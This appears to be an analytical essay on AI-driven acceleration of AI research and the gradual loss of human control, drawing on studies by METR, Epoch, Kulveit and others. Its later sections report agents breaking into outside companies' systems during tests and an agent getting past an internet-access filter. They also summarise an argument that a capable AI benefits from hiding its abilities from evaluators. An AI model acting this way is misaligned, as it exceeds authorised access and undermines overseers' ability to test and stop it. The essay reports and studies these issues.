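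By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every day that a person worked. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than the people. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a list of AI research tasks that Epoch AI wrote to help companies describe their work in the same terms. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the output. That suggests people still do most of the planning, although counting words understates its importance, since an instruction as short as "stop this experiment" may be the most valuable advice a researcher gets all week.

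The companies produced all of these shares themselves, and outsiders have not checked them.

### How much faster is progress?

Epoch's Capabilities Index is the best available measure for the whole field. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. The acceleration began ten months before Claude Code was released, so AI-written code is unlikely to have caused it.

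The rate has hardly changed since. With data up to September 2026, Epoch put it at about 14 points a year over the previous two years. During that time, Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from a few per cent to more than 90 per cent. Tyler would expect this. However, a point on the index may not represent as much progress at 160 as at 130, so progress could have accelerated somewhat even though the index rose in a straight line.

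Another common measure is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes these measurements. Anthropic cites them as evidence of acceleration, because the length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. In its examples, Claude could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that. But the length doubled about four and a half times in the first year and only three times in the second, when Claude was taking over the coding. Three models are too few to show a slowdown, but they don't show that AI's help sped up progress either. METR's tests also can't measure much beyond 16 hours, so they may miss any later acceleration.

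The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which drew on confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It estimated that AI might be responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI's help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

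The field as a whole did not speed up that much, at least on Epoch's index. The best score rose 17 points between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It would have risen about 27 points if it had started rising 1.9 times as fast in October 2025. METR may have measured something the index does not. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, since a company that starts behind can improve quickly without moving the best score much.

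In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discussed an earlier burst of progress. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

### Asking engineers how much AI helps

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and a well-known experiment gives good reason to agree.

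In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers and listed 246 tasks from software projects the programmers already worked on. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19 per cent slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed still matters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cited the difficulty of getting accurate answers to surveys about AI speedups when it examined Anthropic's claims.

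When METR tried to repeat the experiment later in 2025, some programmers refused to take part or held back certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The results pointed towards a speed-up, but they probably left out many of the tasks where AI helped most. In a 2026 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, though these figures are again self-reported.

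Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to judge whether AI helps research enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They assume that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year and that research effort has also been tripling yearly. That efficiency gain adds about 7 points to Epoch's index. At their threshold, where each point makes research 15 per cent more productive, those 7 points would nearly triple research effort, so better AI could replace the yearly growth in people and computers.

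Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and spreading that gain over the 16 points between two Claude models gives the estimate of 9 per cent a point. If the true gain were twofold, the estimate would be only about 4 per cent. For it to reach 15 per cent, engineers would have to be about nine times as productive as they were without AI.

### From 45 times the code to twice the speed

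Part of the gap between code and progress exists because research needs more than code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Much of the rest was spent on computers. Another estimate suggests that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs.

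Economists often use a formula in which each input keeps the same share of the budget. If staff pay is a third of the cost of research and staff become four times as productive, this formula implies that research effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is close to the 1.7 implied by METR's figures, but the match could be a coincidence. Pay may no longer be a third of the cost, and the true productivity gain may be well below fourfold.

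People's attention is also scarce. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, a study of work at Anthropic found that agents spend about 80 per cent of a session waiting for human input. Faster replies from people would therefore save much more time than faster agents. The share of sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

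This repeats the 2013 argument about laboratories, with the machines sitting idle. It has the same weakness, because an idle agent costs very little. Engineers can start more agents than they have time to answer, so a lot of waiting among agents does not prove that the whole company is waiting. Still, NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer who described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". The study relied on internal data and 17 interviews, and two of its four authors work for Anthropic.

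AI is also much better at some parts of research than others. Anthropic tests each model it releases by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system. On average, the resulting code ran about 3 times as fast as the original in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. We should expect machines to do well at this kind of task, because the goal is fixed and the model can time each attempt.

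Even a gain that large has a limited effect if it applies to only one part of the work. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, two training processes cost the same, and making one of them 52 times cheaper cuts the total cost by slightly less than half.

A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, then had various models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for an earlier model. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as evidence for acceleration, but Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better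 only about 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would do better about 42 per cent of the time, which is impressive but not enough to justify letting it decide yet.

Anthropic's most ambitious test had agents investigate whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's results and those of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, after a combined 800 hours of work and about 18,000 dollars of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the high score did not mean the problem was fully solved.

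### Are people reviewing less often?

Tyler predicted that people would hold code reviews less often as they gained confidence in the machines. The reverse happened first at Anthropic, where Claude produced so much code that human review became a new bottleneck, so the company had Claude check every proposed change as well. When the company tested this on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website.

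People are almost certainly reading a smaller share of the code, though. Suppose an engineer spent 20 minutes a day reading colleagues' code in 2024. Reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take 15 hours a day. Engineers must therefore be skimming most of the code or not reading it at all, whatever the rules require.

Anthropic's monitoring of its agents shows more clearly how far people have withdrawn. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its main platform at any one time, and an automatic monitor screened every action before it took place. Each week, a separate system picked out about 100,000 transcripts for more automated checks and sent about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000, to people.

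People still seem to be involved in most code changes at Google. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, reports that AI writes more than 75 per cent of Google's production code, but that only 11.9 per cent of proposed changes go through with very little human interaction.

So reviews are becoming less thorough, as Tyler expected, partly because trust has grown. Anthropic says its staff have had to correct Claude less and less over the past year. By its own count, in which a Claude model judges the results, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But people may also be checking less because they can't keep up. A company that stops reading code for lack of time is not making the "controlled ascent" that Tyler described. Trust can also fall, as when OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents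 broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

### Has recursive self-improvement begun?

Recursive self-improvement usually means that AI systems improve AI systems, but people disagree about how much of the work the systems must do themselves. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some definitions cover any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in human history. Tyler's intelligence explosion fits this broad definition. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor without people, and says this has not happened.

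Company statements often fall between the two. Anthropic told investors that using each version of Claude to build the next was "continuously accelerating our pace of development". The blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that by the end of November the laboratory was crediting recursive self-improvement for advances in its Gemini models. These companies know more about their own work than outsiders do, but they also benefit from telling investors that they have found a way to keep speeding up.

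Some people who see AI development accelerating do not welcome it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for regulation and a broader slowdown in AI development.

Published research supports a weaker claim than the companies make. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, found that AI systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes. The studies it surveyed did not establish that this improvement reliably accelerates. Huxiu describes one experiment in which a medium-sized model edited its own internal parameters, improved for eight rounds in a row, and gained 6.6 percentage points on new mathematics problems. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. Eight gains in a row are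 not enough to show that each round made the next one easier, as Good's argument requires.

Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems. Most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so people could leave that to Claude and spend their time directing far more work. This is a good argument for a large speed-up, but not for continued compounding. If choosing directions is 5 per cent of the original work and people never get faster at it, research can become at most 20 times as fast, however good Claude gets at everything else.

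### Evidence that could settle the argument

Both views predict most of what has happened so far. Tyler expects machines to do more of the work while progress follows its existing trend. The phase view also allows years of modest gains while people still do some essential part of the research. So a rise from 26 to 80 per cent in the share of research that Claude leads would not settle the argument, even if Epoch's index kept rising by 14 points a year. Steady growth after people had stopped limiting the work would be much stronger evidence for Tyler. The phase view would gain support if the yearly gain doubled and then kept growing even though companies had stopped adding researchers and computers.

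Companies are far from holding those inputs constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Claude's work inside Anthropic, valued at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Some of the recent speed-up may therefore come from using far more AI, as well as better AI. The agents' share of OpenAI's research computing power can't keep growing this fast for long. If it started at 0.1 per cent, it is now 10 per cent and can grow at most another tenfold.

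The speed of progress alone is also an unreliable sign of whether AI self-improvement is amplifying itself. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the feedback from each improvement to the next can become strong enough to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast without such feedback. The paper suggests measuring the parts of this feedback loop instead, including how well improvements carry over into the next system and how long each round of development takes.

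Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring one of those parts directly, with a randomised trial of how much extra AI capability adds to productivity. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, keep their computing power equal, and compare their progress. If one more point on Epoch's index made the teams with the newer model 15 per cent more productive, the loop would be at the threshold. The company would need to measure the results of the research rather than rely on the teams' own estimates, since METR's programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

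## If people drop out gradually, is the result still a break with human-driven development?

A trial like that could show whether AI research was about to accelerate, but not whether people still directed it or benefited from it. Both can change while the pace of progress stays on trend, and the result would be a break in kind. In many biological partnerships, one side slowly lost its independence, which gives some idea of where gradual change can lead.

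### Partners, parasites and mitochondria

Biologists call any close and lasting association between species a symbiosis, even if one of them suffers from it. In a mutualism, both species do better than they would apart, while in parasitism one gains and the other is harmed. How much the partners need each other is a separate matter. The fig and its wasp are obligate mutualists, which means neither can reproduce without the other. A tapeworm needs its host just as badly, but the host would be healthier without it.

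A symbiosis between people and machines may or may not benefit people. Humanity depends on machines in general almost as completely as a fig depends on the wasp that pollinates it, since eight billion people could not feed themselves without engines and fertiliser plants. It doesn't yet depend that much on AI. AI systems depend on people for nearly everything, from mining copper to replacing failed chips, so for now AI is the more dependent partner.

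The mitochondria in our cells show how far such a relationship can change. They descend from a free-living bacterium that began living inside another microbe more than a billion years ago. Most of the bacterium's genes later moved to the host's nucleus or disappeared. Mitochondria now supply most of a cell's energy and can no longer survive outside it.

According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that people and AI could one day merge in a similar way into a single "evolutionary individual". Such an individual reproduces as a whole and passes on its traits, so natural selection acts on it as well as on its parts. People and AI would therefore need some kind of joint offspring. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) thought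 this would only require copying the parents' AI onto a device for the child.

This might happen first in businesses. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) imagines a firm whose routines, training and decision rules are all stored in an AI system. The owners could copy the system to a new site and hire new people around it, and the second firm would resemble the first as a child resembles a parent. Competition might then favour firms whose staff followed the AI's instructions.

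By Rainey's own account, today's language models don't meet the requirement, because companies retrain and update them without any human-AI pair reproducing. Selection through families would also be slow. If parents passed an AI to their children every 25 years, ten rounds of selection would take 250 years, while AI companies release new models every few months. The business version is more plausible, but nobody has shown it happening.

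The comparison is more useful for thinking about control. In the merger that produced our cells, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other, a bacterium, became the mitochondrion. Rainey points out that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that started the merger will end up in control. People made AI, but they could still end up "as the mitochondria", essential but subordinate. A gradual merger can still be a break in kind, because the bacterium's descendants are now parts of something else, even though it need not have stopped being an independent organism on any particular day.

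Mitochondria at least survived, because cells need them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the same work. Tractors similarly replaced American working horses.

### AI as one more cultural technology

The case for continuity starts from where AI gets its knowledge. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use what other people know, and argues that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. A market price, for example, sums up what thousands of producers and buyers know, so people can use it without understanding the whole industry. Likewise, someone who asks a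 chatbot for a job application letter is getting help from thousands of earlier applicants and from the workers who rated the chatbot's answers.

The idea that AI is a new way of drawing on human culture fits the joint-system view very well. If it is right, AI's growing role continues something that began with language, and people are not handing over to machines. Farrell and colleagues still expect AI to have large effects, because print, an earlier technology of this kind, helped bring about the French Revolution.

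They are right about where the knowledge came from, but that doesn't settle what AI can do with it. A medical student also learns from other people's books, and can later treat patients without asking the writers. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues could write that AI systems were very far from the human ability to act in a changing world, revise beliefs and form new goals. Since then, Anthropic's agents have designed and run their own experiments, but people chose the problem, so the part of the claim about goals has held up better than the rest.

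The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend continuity on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, and more and more human jobs to consist of controlling it. The slow spread is a good reason to doubt that economic growth will suddenly change speed. Whether there is a break in kind depends on whether people keep the work of controlling AI, which machines might also take over. At Anthropic, automatic monitors already do most of the checking.

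Some defenders of continuity concede the break in kind. Edge's *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* describes people and machines as parts of one immense connected brain, much as Tyler might, and expects the human contribution to "gradually fade". It compares people to this brain's neurons, which is hardly reassuring because a neuron takes part in decisions without making any.

### How institutions could stop needing people

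Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the judgement to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know when arithmetic would help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI is different because it can increasingly do the task and exercise the judgement. When looms replaced weavers, there was other work that only people could do. If machines can also do that other work, the people they replace may have no work to move to.

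Jan Kulveit also co-wrote the essay on cyborg periods, but this argument is about influence rather than performance. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these institutions have always needed people to function.

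People usually have money to spend because employers need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, so companies mostly make what people want. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives even a dictator some reason to educate the population and to avoid enraging the army, since soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer can run the factory without the strikers. Suppose a government collects 100 billion dollars a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on people's work. If half the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose 40 per cent of its revenue. Now suppose wages stay the same, but AI companies that can operate without human workers grow until they pay an additional 1,900 billion a year in taxes. The same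 strike would cost the government 2 per cent of its revenue. The country would be far richer, but the government would have much less reason to listen to workers.

Kulveit and colleagues find a precedent in states that live on oil. Such states can pay for their armies and reward powerful supporters without taxing the public, so they depend less on its consent. Norway is an exception, having remained a democracy through half a century of large oil revenues, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Its government also still needs Norwegian teachers, police and engineers, and we have no example of a state that needs almost nobody.

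The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed living people to spread them. A movement that persuaded its members to stop eating would soon die out, so there is a limit to how harmful a successful idea can be. If AI systems produce most writing and exchange much of it with each other, that limit weakens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes otherwise fairly sceptical of the paper, calls this a great point.

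Kulveit and colleagues argue that each of these institutions could go wrong separately, and that the connections between them could make things worse instead of correcting the problem. If people lose their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. They argue that this would not solve the problem, because the public would then depend on the state for its income just as the state stopped depending on the public for its revenue. AI companies would also have more money to spend on lobbying against the tax.

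This could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden advance. A firm replaces its managers because its competitors have, and a government automates its army because a rival might. People could remain prosperous while losing influence, or they could become unable to afford land and energy because AI companies outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

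So Tyler could be right that progress will stay on trend, and people could still lose their influence over it.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that stories of gradual decline leave out conflict. They include feedback that speeds the decline but hardly any that counters it, as if a society would watch itself lose power and do nothing. Jedlička expects strikes, political movements and differences between countries. He also thinks the biggest upheaval might come before the machines arrive, because people act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is failing, and fear of AI could change politics whether or not it is justified.

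This is a strong objection to treating the decline as inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still need the people who take part, so they may no longer work if a society waits for clear evidence of decline.

British kings come up on both sides of this argument. The government still collects taxes in the king's name, although he has no say in how much it collects or spends, which shows that formal authority can long outlast real power. But kings lost that power in open conflict. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that many English politicians had invited. If people lose power to AI in the same way, we should expect a fight at some point, and people would at least know it was happening.

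Another objection is that people will own the machines. Someone who lives on shares in AI companies doesn't need a wage, and could use a good AI adviser to invest as well as anyone. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners, who started the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to the new industrialists. Living on shares alone is also riskier than living on a mixture of shares and wages, because someone who can't work, like a pensioner who loses her pension, can't earn back what she loses. If nearly everyone lived this way, nearly everyone would depend on courts and governments continuing to respect their property.

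Making AI systems do as their owners wish may not keep the owners in control. A commenter in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that even complete technical success would not be enough, because nobody knows what to do with it. Much depends on whom the systems obey. If a ministry's AI serves the ministry as an institution, the minister may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the minister personally, one person gains power that thousands of officials used to share. Critics can fairly call the second case an ordinary seizure of power, but most people would have lost their influence in both cases.

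Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post by Kulveit (2025), asks whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad at all. The aristocracy lost influence as economies grew, and few people regret it. This objection questions whether the break would be bad, but doesn't deny that there would be one. The comparison is also limited, because aristocrats lost power to other people in a society that still needed human workers, so their grandchildren could get jobs.

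### Does AI's dependence on people protect them?

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us, as we depend on animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a model in which families of AI systems compete, and those that get more resources become more common. In the model, depending on us is not enough by itself to make AI systems treat us kindly.

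Suppose ten AI families compete, and one spends a tenth of its resources helping people. This makes people richer, and they buy more computing from all ten. The helpful family falls behind because it used its own resources on a benefit that its rivals share. It can keep up only if people favour it over its rivals. In the model, they do this by restoring helpful systems first after a failure that disables many copies at once.

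For this to work, people have to recognise which systems are helpful, and the systems must not be able to restore themselves. Both conditions could fail. Checking AI systems takes effort, and people who don't do it still get most of the benefit of other people's checking. The result for AI that can't restore itself at all offers some comfort, because a shrinking human population also weakens the AI, and under the model's assumptions AI never drives human numbers to zero.

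Mohseni asks a simpler question, which is whether trade with AI could keep people at least as well off as they were before it. He assumes that AI systems act as if they had goals of their own, and that these goals include no concern for people. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help. Cooperation is then worth at most 1 − θ to the AI, so it would leave people at most that share of the world's resources. If AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, people need a share of 1/s to be as well off as before. Trade can therefore protect them only if

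1/s < 1 − θ

If s is 10, people need a tenth of the resources, and trade stops protecting them once AI can produce 90 per cent of its output alone. If s is 100, trade can protect them until that share reaches 99 per cent. Once AI can produce all of its output alone, trade can't protect people however productive they become.

Even below that point, the terms might be poor. The only employer in a remote town can pay just enough to keep people from leaving, and an AI with a strong bargaining position could do the same.

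The ability to do damage, for instance by cutting off the power, could also protect people. If they could destroy a fifth of the AI's output, the loss would exceed the tenth of resources they needed. But if the AI became ten times as capable and people could do no more damage than before, they could destroy only 2 per cent of its output. That would be too little unless their productivity had risen more than fivefold. People will always need some land, food and energy, so they can't rely on needing less and less.

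These results depend on assumptions that Mohseni states, above all that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. An AI with modest goals might also leave people alone, since it would have no use for what they own. The model is most useful for showing that a friendly relationship based on need lasts only as long as the need, unless something else takes the need's place.

### How many people does AI need?

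In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep running and growing if every human died. Robots would have to mine quartz, make chips, run power stations and repair one another. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to reach this point within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

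Lee has written for years about robots arriving later than expected. Six years earlier, he had watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at a university and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The technology worked, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots face harder problems, because they have nothing as sensitive as a human hand and break down far more often than a human body. Lee also doubts that textbooks contain everything AI would need to know. He thinks that if all the world's chip workers vanished but left their machines and manuals behind, restarting the factories could take decades.

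Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, in which case better AI would make existing robots much more useful. She also expects companies to train AI on the chip workers' unwritten knowledge, because it would be very profitable. Lee's examples are better evidence about the past few years than Cotra's expectations are about the next ten, but the robots he describes were developed without AI that could redesign them, so neither forecast deserves much confidence.

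Cotra and Lee disagree less about the present. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee doesn't object. She would like somebody to measure the number properly and track it as it falls.

A fall in the number of people involved would matter long before it reached zero. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes every important decision and people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work it directs. Lee thinks this would be possible at least a decade before AI became fully independent of people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Licklider would have called these people parts of a humanly extended machine.

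AI would still depend on people in such a society, but most people would gain little from that dependence. Mohseni shows that when several groups can supply the same thing, competition drives each group's reward down to what it would get without a deal. If AI needed ten million manual workers and almost anyone could do the work, eight billion people would be competing for ten million places. A few thousand chip engineers with rare skills could demand far more, but the influence would belong to them rather than to humanity as a whole.

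People also supply goals, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Mohseni quotes, expects this to keep AI subservient however intelligent it becomes. If he is right, the people who control the AI become the stronger party, and everyone else has to rely on their goodwill. Setting goals can also become a formality, much as choosing moves has in correspondence chess.

People could start to drop out well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. Suppose one newspaper editor reads every article, while another approves whatever the AI drafts and can publish ten times as much. If readers and advertisers reward quantity, the second editor will outcompete the first, and will still sign off every page but no longer decide anything.

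### The pauses of 2026

The clearest role people still have is deciding whether AI development may proceed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported that it had halted its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

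In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after the agent being trained got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company also said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

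So people could still stop AI development at the companies where AI did much of the work. Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, but that gave it no control over whether the training continued. Anyone who thinks a machine-driven phase had begun by 2026 has to explain why a few executives could interrupt it.

These companies also lost time in a competitive market by pausing, which is some evidence against the claim that competitive pressure always prevails. But each company stopped only its own work, mostly for weeks, while its rivals carried on. In February, Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to pausing. Semafor reported that it would no longer stop for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

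The stoppages also followed incidents that people had noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in three days after it ended, and OpenAI took another four days to find that its own agents were probably responsible. A more capable system might leave less evidence. Mohseni shows that if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI does better by hiding its ability, even if it means no harm. Tests would then be least informative for the systems that people most needed to understand. He recommends that decisions to halt not depend on capability alone, and that people secure commitments about the future while they can still refuse to continue.

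In Lo and Zhao's model, people can make helpful behaviour common by restricting other systems, but once the restrictions end, the behaviour gradually disappears unless people keep rewarding it. A pause gives engineers time to add safeguards, and the outcome afterwards depends on whether those safeguards last.

OpenAI could stop its training runs because hardly anyone outside the company needed them to continue. Systems that do essential work are harder to stop. If a country's hospitals, power stations and tax offices all ran on AI, its government would still have the legal right to switch the AI off for two weeks, but it might not be able to keep people alive during that time.
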